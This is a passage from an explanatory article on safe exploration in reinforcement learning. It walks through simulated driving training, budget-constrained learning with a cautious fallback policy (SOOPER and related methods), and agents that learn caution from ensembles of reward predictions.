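where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared and $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road. Suppose one agent trains only at $\mu = 1$ and learns to brake 11 metres before an obstacle. Another trains at values between 0.7 and 1.3, the range Sisask and colleagues used, and learns to brake at 15 metres, which is just enough for the most slippery road it has met.

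| True friction | Distance needed | Agent trained at 1.0 | Agent trained at 0.7 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.8 m | Stops | Stops |
| 0.8 | 12.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 16 km/h | Stops |
| 0.3 | 32.8 m | Hits it at 41 km/h | Hits it at 37 km/h |

At a friction of 0.8, the second agent is safe even though it may never have met that exact value, because it trained on both higher and lower ones. At 0.3, which is typical of a snowy road, its training hardly helps. Extending the range down to 0.2 would cover snow, but an agent that couldn't tell how slippery the road was would then have to brake about 50 metres before every obstacle or drive much more slowly, even on dry asphalt. It could avoid this by estimating the friction, for example from how the car responded the last time it braked gently.

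Sisask and colleagues did not give their agents the road's friction, which is also hidden in real driving. They also randomly strengthened or weakened each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without that variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. This mismatch arose even between two simulators, before any real car was involved. In Gigaflow, by contrast, each driver receives its own vehicle's settings as input, which a real car would have to measure.

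Randomising the simulation, like hard-coding a rule, covers only the variations engineers anticipate, so training an agent on a range of friction values does not prepare it for a burst tyre.

### Cameras and people

Real cars must also work out where everything is, whereas Gigaflow agents receive positions directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that a working system would need much closer modelling of sensors. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a paper on moving driving policies to real vehicles, explains that a policy that does well in simulation can fail on the road because it relies on information that only the simulator provides and on controls tuned to the simulated car.

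One solution, used in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), is to train a policy on exact positions and then use it to teach a second policy that sees only simulated images. The student drives, and the teacher supplies the action the student should have taken. This method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from the images. The student still needs further training to handle real camera images.

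Human behaviour is harder to randomise in simulation than friction. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well among copies of an agent but are incompatible with human drivers. Sisask and colleagues found such a convention when they staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line changed which car gave way only once. Two copies can settle on any rule, but a person on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

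Recordings of people driving can help correct such habits, so Cornelisse and colleagues add a small amount of this data to self-play. Adapting to unfamiliar streets may require only a map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing policy to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without recordings of people driving there.

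### What happens on real roads

Companies now use simulated experience to train cars meant for public roads, usually alongside real driving data. General Motors trains policies in an abstract simulator called Boxworld, which runs 50,000 times faster than real time. Snyder (2026) reports in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* that half an hour of teaching can transfer the equivalent of 12 hours of Boxworld training to a model that uses realistic sensor data, but he gives no crash rates on real roads. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, is adding self-play to a system based on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, because road miles alone provide too little practice with rare dangers.

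The largest safety record comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes large-scale simulation and reinforcement learning as parts of Waymo's system, and Waymo (2026) says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

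These figures show that a system trained partly in simulation can drive safely among people. How much of that safety came from simulated crashes is unclear, because the system also uses real driving experience, several kinds of sensor and safety checks that run while the car drives. The taxis also stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). None of the figures come from a car that learned to drive by self-play alone.

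Waabi, another self-driving company, tries to measure how realistic its simulator is. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the simulator has a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. Raquel Urtasun, the company's founder, argues that developers should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on it. That is easiest for ordinary driving, where real examples are plentiful. Serious crashes are the main reason to use a simulator, but their realism is hardest to prove because nobody can safely repeat them on a road to check the result.

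## A race car that learns on the track without crashing

A policy that learned to drive in a simulator may be wrong about how a real car responds. Its designers can accept slow, careful driving or let the policy keep learning on the real car, where its mistakes do damage. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a remote-controlled race car keep learning. Their method, SOOPER, switches to a cautious backup policy whenever the learner's next action might lead to too much harm.

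García and Fernández used an earlier version of this idea in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They started with a safe but imperfect controller and added small random changes to its actions. Whenever the agent entered a state too far from every state in its memory, the original controller took over. They tested this on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. SOOPER replaces their yes-or-no test of familiarity with an estimate of how much harm could still follow.

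### A budget for harm

Sutton and Barto's office robot could make up for flat batteries by collecting more cans, because its reward combined both in one number. A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate. After each step, the agent receives a reward and also a cost, which measures the harm done in that step. The designer sets a budget $d$, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

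where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of its costs. However much reward a policy earns, it is ruled out if its expected cost is over the budget.

Wendl and colleagues require the agent to be safe throughout training, not only at the end. The policy $\pi_n$ used in each episode $n$, including the first, must satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$, which keeps its expected cost within the budget $d$. Returns may be low while the agent is learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, had proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard way to study safe exploration. They also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress, which Wendl and colleagues use.

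The budget limits the expected cost, so a single episode can still go far over it. Suppose a crash costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and $d$ is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, each episode may have up to a 1% chance of a crash, which allows a 53% chance of at least one crash over 75 episodes. To keep the chance over all 75 episodes to 1%, the designer would need a budget of about 0.00013. Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash after 100 steps counts as only 0.37, so a budget of 0.01 allows a 2.7% chance of such a crash.

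Many algorithms for constrained problems aim to meet their limit only by the end of training, and some still exceed it then. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested two common ones, including CPO, with a limit on falls. Both met the limit on a simulated running task where staying safe was easy. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, CPO was allowed 0.05 falls per episode but settled at 0.96, about 19 times the limit. Its robot fell more often than one trained with ordinary PPO and earned a tenth of the reward. These algorithms penalise a fall only after it has happened. The agent in *SafeExplorer* has a recovery policy that intervenes before a fall, which kept falls low.

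### The cautious policy in reserve

SOOPER's prior policy has to stay within the budget from the first episode, before the agent has any experience of the real environment. Nobody knows exactly how that environment behaves, so the policy must be safe in every version the designers consider plausible.

Wendl and colleagues obtained such policies in two ways. For most of the simulated tests, they varied the simulator's settings during training and added to the cost wherever different settings led to different next states. The policy therefore learned to avoid situations where simulator errors would matter most. When recorded data was all they had, they trained an ensemble of models on it and penalised actions for which the models predicted different results. This keeps the policy close to situations in the recordings.

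The prior policy is also a useful starting point for learning. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal with half the radius of the one used to train its prior policy. Learners that started from scratch failed within the 200 episodes allowed, even when a safe policy could take over. A learner that started from the prior policy but had only an emergency brake as its fallback stayed safe, but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Past experience therefore both prevented harm and showed the learner roughly where the goal was.

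### When the cautious policy takes over

The agent also learns a model of the environment, an ensemble of neural networks that predict what each action will lead to. The spread of their predictions, $\sigma$, measures epistemic uncertainty.

Ideally, the agent would work out the cost of an action in the worst model that is still consistent with its data, but finding that model takes too much computation. SOOPER uses a simpler upper bound. It predicts costs with the average of the ensemble and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

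$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The sum starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and assumes that the prior policy chooses every action after that. A real episode then runs as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The program computes $Q$ for that action and adds the costs already incurred in the episode.
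3. If the total is below $d$, the agent takes the action, and the process repeats from the next state.
4. If the total is $d$ or more, the prior policy takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 6 when the learner proposes a fast turn close to a tyre. The table leaves out discounting.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who drives next |
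|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast turn, early in training | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | Prior policy |
| The same turn, after more data | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Learner |
| Familiar turn that brushes the tyre | 6 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 9.7 | Learner |

The fast turn was no more dangerous early in training than later, but early on the agent knew too little about it to use the rest of its budget there. The familiar turn has a higher predicted cost, but the agent could have taken it from the start because it can be fairly sure that the cost won't be much higher than predicted.

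The learner did not take the fast turn the first time, so the drop in the penalty must come from other experience, such as similar turns at slightly lower speeds. If the ensemble generalises well from those turns, the agent can learn that an action is safe before trying it.

The test covers one action followed by a handover to the prior policy, so the learner's later plans don't matter. This gives the learner more freedom than copying the prior policy. It can enter a corner faster than the prior policy would, as long as the prior policy could take over from there and stay within the budget. Amodei and colleagues described the same principle in 2016, using the example of a dive that is acceptable if there is still time to pull out.

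### Exploring inside the model

Between real episodes, the learner practises on drives that the learned model generates, where collisions do no damage. A generated episode ends as soon as the handover rule would apply, and the learner then receives a deliberately low estimate of the return the prior policy would have earned from that point.

Suppose the prior policy would earn about 20 more points by going the long way round the tyres. A learner that triggers a handover gets only those 20 points. If another line earns 35 without triggering one, the learner will learn to prefer it. It therefore learns to avoid handovers only when it can safely earn more without them.

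Wendl and colleagues tested training without these early endings on a pole-swinging task and a simulated race car. The learner kept incurring high costs because its training included no information about when the prior policy would take over. With the early endings, costs fell and handovers became rarer as training went on.

In the model, the learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where $\sigma$ is large. Uncertainty therefore raises an action's penalty under the handover rule but also raises the learner's reward for taking it. The bonus works like the optimistic rules for slot machines. Such optimism would be reckless at the edge of a roof, but here the handover rule limits where it can lead.

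The agent needs the bonus because, unlike a slot machine player, it can choose only among policies that it can show to be safe, and the best policy may not be among them yet. Suppose the fastest safe line passes close to a tyre, but the agent can so far certify only wide detours. To certify the fast line, it needs data on how the car turns at speed, and gathering that data may earn no extra reward. An agent that sought only reward might keep taking the best detour forever, much as false alarms about harmless rooms could last indefinitely in the lava example.

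Researchers use the term "expansion" for deliberately enlarging this safe set. Earlier methods often began with a phase of pure exploration, in which the agent ignored its task and could perform arbitrarily badly. SOOPER's bonus makes the agent expand the set while working on its task.

### What the proofs assume

Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every learning episode. At the start of an episode, the prior policy is safe by assumption. An action then passes the test only if handing over to the prior policy straight afterwards would keep the expected total cost below $d$. After every permitted action, the agent can therefore still hand over, and the prior policy will keep the expected total within the budget for the rest of the episode.

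The second theorem concerns reward. The cumulative regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best safe policy's return and the agent's. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average difference shrinks towards zero. For example, if the regret grew with the square root of the number of episodes, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would multiply it by 10 and cut the average difference to a tenth. The actual bound has another factor, which depends on how much there is to learn about the environment, and the guarantee holds only if this factor also grows slowly.

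Both theorems assume that the environment's response changes smoothly with the state and action, and that its randomness follows a bell curve. Without some smoothness, the car could not use data from one turn to predict what would happen in a slightly faster one. Two other assumptions matter most for safety.

The first is that the prior policy is safe in every plausible version of the environment. If the designers have overlooked something, such as a patch of oil on the track, the prior policy may itself be dangerous. The learner cannot correct this, because the handover rule switches to the prior policy whenever the learner's own action looks too risky.

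The second is that the uncertainty estimate is calibrated, meaning the real environment lies within the range the model gives. Suppose all members of the ensemble have learned the same mistake about the fast turn, and predict a cost of 3 with a penalty of 0.5 when the true cost is 5. The test gives 9.5 and allows the turn, although the expected total is 11. Wendl and colleagues found their ensembles reliable in practice, but there is no guarantee that the members of a neural ensemble will disagree wherever they are wrong.

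The researchers also tested SOOPER when one of the theory's assumptions did not hold. They disturbed the agent's actions by random amounts of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. This noise did not have the form that the theorems require, and the prior policies had trained without any disturbance. SOOPER still met its budgets on all five tasks in the main comparison, which suggests that it can tolerate some errors in the theory's description of the world if the prior policy is cautious enough.

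### From five simulated tasks to a real car

In the main comparison, each agent started with a prior policy from one version of a simulated environment and then learned in another. The tasks included swinging up a pole, walking with a humanoid body and steering a race car. Some versions differed in the length of the pole or the strength of the motors. For the race car, only the second version modelled how the tyres interact with the ground.

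SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. When another method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The other methods included two standard algorithms for constrained problems and SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. All of them started with the same prior policies. The costs were averages over batches of 128 episodes, so they support the claim about expected cost, but individual episodes may have exceeded the budget.

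In one further test, the agent saw the pole only as three small greyscale images in a row, but it still stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible return. In another, its prior policy came entirely from 2 million recorded steps of a robot moving among obstacles. SOOPER improved on that policy without exceeding the budget and did better than the other methods.

The real car received a new command 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked its position. Wendl and colleagues started it with a prior policy from a physics simulator and repeated the training five times. By the end, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its average measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

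"Without crashing" needs a qualification, because collisions with tyres were scored by the car's kinetic energy on impact. A collision at twice the speed counted four times as much, and a light touch counted little. This is a sensible measure for a small car among tyres, but it would not suit an accident that is unacceptable at any speed.

They also ran the car with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real track, about ten minutes of driving, and again it improved within the budget. But the simulator-trained policy drove the car for those recordings. Ten minutes of real data was enough because that policy could already collect it without doing serious damage.

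Someone also had to return the car to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues say that learning without these resets is still an open problem, as is guaranteeing that an agent stays out of particular states.

### Learning caution in a sandbox

SOOPER relies on a policy that is already safe. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid needing one by training an agent to recognise risk in unfamiliar conditions (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). They compare the agent to an experienced driver in a rental car who does not yet know how the brakes respond or how wide the car is. She drives slowly and takes wide turns for the first few minutes, then speeds up as she gets used to the car.

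Their method, CARL, first trains an ensemble in a range of "sandbox" environments, such as simulations, where catastrophes do no harm. A hidden property, such as the width of the car, varies between environments, so the ensemble learns the range of results an action might have when the width is unknown. In the new environment, the agent compares possible sequences of actions by their predicted return minus a penalty for the predicted risk of catastrophe. As it gains experience there, its predictions become more precise.

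Another version of CARL, which needs no labels for catastrophes, ranks each action sequence by the average of the worst half of its predicted returns. Suppose a tight turn has ten predicted outcomes, six with a return of 100 and four with −50, while a wide turn always returns 30. The tight turn has the better overall average, 40 against 30, but its worst half averages −20, so the agent takes the wide turn.

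Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks, in most cases under conditions well outside those in the sandbox. The clearest result came from a simulated car that had to turn a corner without touching the edges of the road. When the car was twice as wide as any in training, the other methods touched an edge in nearly every episode. The version of CARL with a catastrophe penalty touched an edge much less often and was the only method to complete the turn. It drove more slowly, took the corner wide, and sometimes backed up before finishing the turn.

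Caution helped little when the agent had to balance a pole about three times as long as any in training. Every method failed in nearly every episode, and CARL only delayed the fall. The version that used the worst half of the predicted returns to identify danger also did badly on some tasks. With a simulated running robot that had lost the use of a front foot, it reached a return of 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version that predicted catastrophes.

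CARL's penalty is also weaker than a budget, because a large enough predicted return can outweigh it. If every option looks bad, the agent has no trusted policy to fall back on. But CARL can transfer experience of danger to conditions for which nobody has prepared a safe policy.

### Checking the budget in every model

Two methods from May 2026 change different parts of SOOPER's approach. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops both the uncertainty penalty and the handover. Its agent samples several possible models of the environment and, before each episode, chooses a policy that stays within the budget in all of them.

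Suppose the budget is 10 units and five models predict that a policy will use 7, 8, 8, 9 and 12. The average is 8.8, but the agent rejects the policy because one model predicts 12. If later data lower that prediction to 9, the agent can use the policy. Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties such as SOOPER's are often too conservative, and that a bonus for exploring needs careful tuning.

They replace the bonus with a requirement that the chosen policy pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. The requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted return already meets it. Once no safe policy can meet it, the agent stops exploring, because little uncertainty remains in the policies it can still choose.

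They prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget, and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. But that policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the prior policy passes to the left of a tyre, and passing to the right would be faster. If every policy in between drives into the tyre, the agent may never discover the faster route.

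The proof still requires the agent to start with a model whose error has a known limit and at least one policy that is safe for every environment within that limit. Vignola and colleagues write that without such assumptions nobody can certify any policy as safe, so the problem of safe exploration is not well defined. The theory may also require a very large number of sampled models, far more than the 30 they used in their tests with a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In those tests the agent stayed within its safety limits, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded them on both tasks.

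The race car learned using five neural networks and 25,000 recorded steps from a safe policy. Its safety budget allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget, while the version that used only the average had higher safety costs. These three runs are evidence of safety but not a guarantee, because the theorems do not cover the neural networks. Simulated experiments compared the method with SOOPER in 25 runs per task, using five different priors. The method stayed safe throughout and earned higher rewards than the safe alternatives.

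### A shield for an agent that has stopped training

The other method applies to agents like those of Moeini and colleagues, which adapt without changing their weights. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent may have information about its remaining budget and still choose an action that is likely to exceed it. They added a shield that checks each possible action before the agent chooses one.

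An ensemble predicts the future cost of each action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. An action keeps its full weight if that prediction is within the remaining budget. Otherwise, its weight shrinks exponentially with the excess. Suppose the agent has 4 left in its budget and would choose equally between two actions with predicted costs of 3 and 6. The second is 2 over budget, so its weight is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Its probability falls from 50% to 12%, but the agent can still choose it.

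SOOPER would have handed over control at that point. Kwon and colleagues prefer a soft rule because a strict one is sensitive to errors in the predictions, and in most of their tests a strict version performed about the same. They compared agents with and without the shield in environments that the agents had not trained on:

| Task | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
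|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged "ant" with a target speed | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Running "half-cheetah" with a target speed | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The shield improved reward and safety in the first two tasks. In the third, it made the agent too cautious, perhaps because the model's predictions were least accurate there. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agents did more harm than the unshielded ones at first and became safer only from the second or third episode.

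Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's safety margin can shrink in one step, given the errors in its predictions. This does not guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget, because the soft rule can still pick an action that exceeds it. When they tested different budgets, the agents stayed within most of them. The agents exceeded the budget mostly when it was close to zero, as it must be to rule out a catastrophe, because even a small error in the predicted cost could then put them over.

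## Learning to be cautious about things never seen before

The race car's designers gave it a cautious policy, trained in advance, and a cost signal that marked what counted as harm. Designers can't supply either for a danger they haven't thought of. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025; first online in 2021) asks whether an agent can work out for itself when to be careful and which action is the careful one.

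Their agent learns from rewards during training and then has to act without further reward or learning. They therefore judge it by its first response to an unfamiliar situation.

### A boot among the digits

The simplest task is a guessing game in which the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which stands for asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number, so nothing marks the eleventh as special. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees a picture of a boot.

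A person would probably take the certain reward of 0.25. An agent that trains one neural network to predict rewards, and takes the action with the highest prediction, chooses the certain reward for less than 2% of clothing pictures. It chooses another action if any of the ten other predictions is above 0.25, and the network has had no experience with boots that would lower those predictions.

The designers could add a novelty detector and program the agent to ask for help whenever the detector fires. Other methods also rely on safety information from the designer. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) confine exploration to a "safe padding" that grows with the agent's knowledge. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and a way to perceive which nearby states are safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues, by contrast,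 wanted the agent to learn caution from the training rewards alone.

Caution here means avoiding risks that come from epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. An agent that avoided every kind of risk would also refuse a good bet on a die it had rolled a million times. The guessing game involves no chance, so a method that guards only against bad luck would treat the boot the same way the single network does.

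### From past rewards to a cautious policy

The method works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks on the digits to predict the reward for each action. The networks agree about digits but may disagree about a boot.
2. Draw $N$ of the networks at random and calculate what the agent's current policy would earn under each.
3. Keep the $k$ networks under which it would earn least, and average their predicted rewards.
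4. Shift the policy towards the actions that would have done better under that average, then return to step 2 with new networks. The researchers ran 100 rounds, so with $N = 20$ they used each network once.

In the fourth step, each action's probability is proportional to its accumulated regret, the amount by which it would have beaten the policy so far. The policy that the procedure is looking for solves

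$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\dots,r_N \sim B}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v(\pi; r_{(j)})\right]$$

Here $B$ is the distribution of reward functions that the ensemble represents, and $v(\pi; r)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward function, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the same scale as a single reward. The sampled reward functions are ordered by the return they give $\pi$, with $r_{(1)}$ giving the lowest, $r_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on.

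This is the ordinary average when $k = N$, and close to the worst case when $k = 1$ and $N$ is large. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains that if $N$ grows while $k/N$ stays fixed, it approaches a standard measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst $k/N$ of the possibilities.

Chen and Bowling devised the $k$-of-$N$ measures in 2012. A more obvious objective would be a single percentile, such as the return that a policy exceeds under 90% of the reward functions. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that optimising a percentile is NP-hard for general kinds of uncertainty, whereas the $k$-of-$N$ problem can be solved efficiently.

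### Ten guesses about an unfamiliar object

Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar object and samples ten reward functions. Picking the object up (action A) earns +10 under eight of them and −20 under the other two. Leaving it alone (action B) earns +1 under all ten. A averages +4, so an agent that maximises expected reward picks the object up. With $k = 2$, the cautious agent compares the actions under the worst two reward functions, where A scores −20 and B scores +1, so it leaves the object alone. Choosing A only some of the time doesn't help, because choosing it with probability $p$ scores $1 - 21p$ under those two functions.

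| Worst samples counted ($k$) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 1 | B |
| 4 | −5 | 1 | B |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1 | A |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | A |

The agent works out which action is cautious, but the designer decides how cautious it should be by choosing $k$ and $N$.

Because the algorithm draws new samples in every round, it can also miss a loss that few networks predict. With these payoffs, an agent that maximises the average picks the object up unless at least 30% of all its networks predict the loss. A 1-of-20 agent refuses when about 2% or more predict it. If only one network in 100 predicts the loss, a draw of 20 leaves that network out 82% of the time, so even the 1-of-20 agent picks the object up.

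### Asking for help, and doing without it

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the guessing agents on pictures of clothing and on handwritten letters. In one version, a single policy had to do well across the whole collection, while in the other, the agent worked out a separate policy for each picture. The table shows how often agents asked for help.

| Pictures | 1-of-20, whole collection | 1-of-20, one picture at a time | Single network |
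|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% | about 2% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% | about 1% |

The large gap between the two versions comes from step 3. A network that predicts low rewards for clothing in general may still predict a high reward for calling this boot a 5. When the agent ranks networks over the whole collection, such a network can count among the worst and make the guess look good. Ranking them for one picture selects the networks that are most pessimistic about that picture. A deployed agent usually faces one situation at a time, so the higher figures are probably more relevant, but ranking this way requires repeating the calculation for every situation.

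The 1-of-20 agent also became more cautious about familiar digits. Working one digit at a time, it named 96.9% of them correctly and asked for help with 2.8%, while the agent that used the average of ten networks named 99.4% correctly. Cautious agents asked for help with nearly every unfamiliar picture when the researchers raised the reward for help from 0.25 to 0.5, and asked less often when they lowered it to 0.1.

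The second task has no help action. Naming digit $a$ gives a reward of $a+1$ if it is right and $-(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong, so a wrong "0" loses about 0.22 and a wrong "9" loses about 1.22. For an agent with no idea which digit it is looking at, each guess has an expected reward of −0.1. Low numbers are the cautious choice because they lose less when wrong, but the agent has to learn this from the rewards. A novelty detector would not be enough, because the task has no designated fallback action. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers on average than the agents that maximised expected reward. The difference was smaller on letters.

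A third task restores the option to ask for help, but help isn't always available. A signal in the input shows whether it is. Asking gives a reward of 0.05 when help is available and −1.22 when it isn't. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low numbers instead, so they had learned more than a habit of asking. But caution lowered accuracy on familiar digits. When help was available, the 1-of-20 agent, working one picture at a time, named 84% of them correctly, compared with 99% for the agent that used the average.

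### Obstacles on the road

The last task needs planning. A car drives along a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side, at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. It can see only two squares ahead, so at top speed it moves farther in one step than it can see. It earns 1 point per square travelled, loses 2 per square off the road, and loses points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only on the shoulders, but in the test they also appear on the road.

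Agents that maximised expected reward almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often. Some of their networks had learned the penalty for obstacles on the shoulder and predicted it for obstacles on the road too, and driving slowly limits the loss if those predictions are right.

This result depends on earlier experience of harm. The agent had data on collisions beside the road, and the input marked obstacles the same way wherever they stood. The prediction of −20 in the ten-sample example also depends on earlier experience of large losses. If an agent has never lost more than a point, its networks are unlikely to predict a loss of 20 for anything, and pessimism about small losses won't keep it away from a catastrophe.

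Mohammedalamen and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time, but their method doesn't yet cover that case. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards. On snow, though, the main unknown is how far the car will slide. The researchers call this assumption strong and write that dropping it may require policies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

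Under that assumption, the procedure provably converges to the best robust policy, even in tasks with no fixed end. The guarantee is loose at the scale of the experiment. With five actions, a discount rate of 0.99 and 100 rounds, it allows a shortfall of more than 44 times the largest possible reward, although no two policies can differ by more than twice that reward. In practice, performance levelled off quickly and varied little between runs. Scaling up is a harder problem, because the method keeps a table of states and evaluates every policy exactly. Even for this small grid, training the networks took about 833 hours of processor time.

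### How much experience caution takes

To test whether the agents had learned caution, the researchers repeated the first task with random noise in the rewards and with 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. With 1%, or 600 digits, counting only the worst samples did not make the agent ask for help more often, because its networks had not yet learned that asking gives a small but steady reward. With 6,000 digits, more robust agents were again more cautious.

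So the agent has to know something well before it can be careful about the rest. Here it needs reliable experience of a safe option, which it can get without meeting anything dangerous. But more data did not always mean more caution, since the effect was stronger with 6,000 digits than with all 60,000. The amount of data may not be the whole explanation, because the training schedules also differed. Based on the batch sizes and numbers of passes in the paper, the networks trained on the fewest digits received about eight times as many weight updates as those trained on the most.

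### When the networks agree about something new

The agent is cautious only where its networks disagree, but like the race car's models, they can all make the same mistake about something new. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble's disagreement is computed without comparing an input to the training inputs, so researchers have to test whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs.

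Networks can agree about something new when it looks like something familiar. When the 1-of-20 agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as o, s, i, l, j or z. Mistaking an "o" for a zero is harmless in a guessing game, but an agent that gathers mushrooms could make the same kind of mistake and accept a poisonous one that looks edible.

Even the help action looks safe because the networks agree on its value without evidence. An earlier version of the paper explains that training tends to shrink the weights behind a constant reward towards zero, so every network predicts 0.25 for asking, whatever the picture. The digits don't show that help is worth 0.25 when the picture is a boot. Asking was the right action because the researchers intended help to remain reliable, but the same kind of agreement could make a dangerous action look safe.

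In that version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that whether a robust policy is cautious depends critically on the distribution of reward functions it uses. They respond that ensembles vary more on novel states than on familiar ones, and that designers could substitute other networks built to represent uncertainty.

Recent tests partly support that answer. *probly* (2026) found that an ensemble clearly beat a single network at distinguishing new kinds of images from those in ImageNet, a large photo collection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that success can depend on the kind of novelty and on how researchers measure disagreement. For example, a measure that compares only the networks' top choices is zero whenever those choices match.

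Other results are weaker. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether five networks trained on intensive-care records would disagree more about newborns. A newborn's record got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar patient's about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that goes off for 5% of familiar patients would catch only about a quarter of the newborns.

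In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), a paper on classifying short-lived objects in the sky, disagreement among six networks scored about 78%, while a dedicated detector scored about 99.6% on the same scale. The networks can agree about an object disguised as a familiar type.

*Position* (2026) argues that part of the problem is built in, because the number of networks caps a common measure of their disagreement. It recommends also estimating how likely an input is, given the training data. The cap doesn't apply directly to Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent, which compares predicted rewards, but that agent doesn't estimate how familiar its input is either. Most of this evidence concerns fixed sets of images or records. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have done much less work on detecting unfamiliar inputs for agents.

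### What caution gives up

Even with perfect uncertainty estimates, the agent needs a safe action to choose. In the driving grid, it can stop, which earns no reward but avoids a collision. On a motorway, though, stopping could be the most dangerous choice. If one action scores −20 under the worst samples and the other −18, an agent following the rule picks the second, and its objective includes no signal that both are unacceptable.

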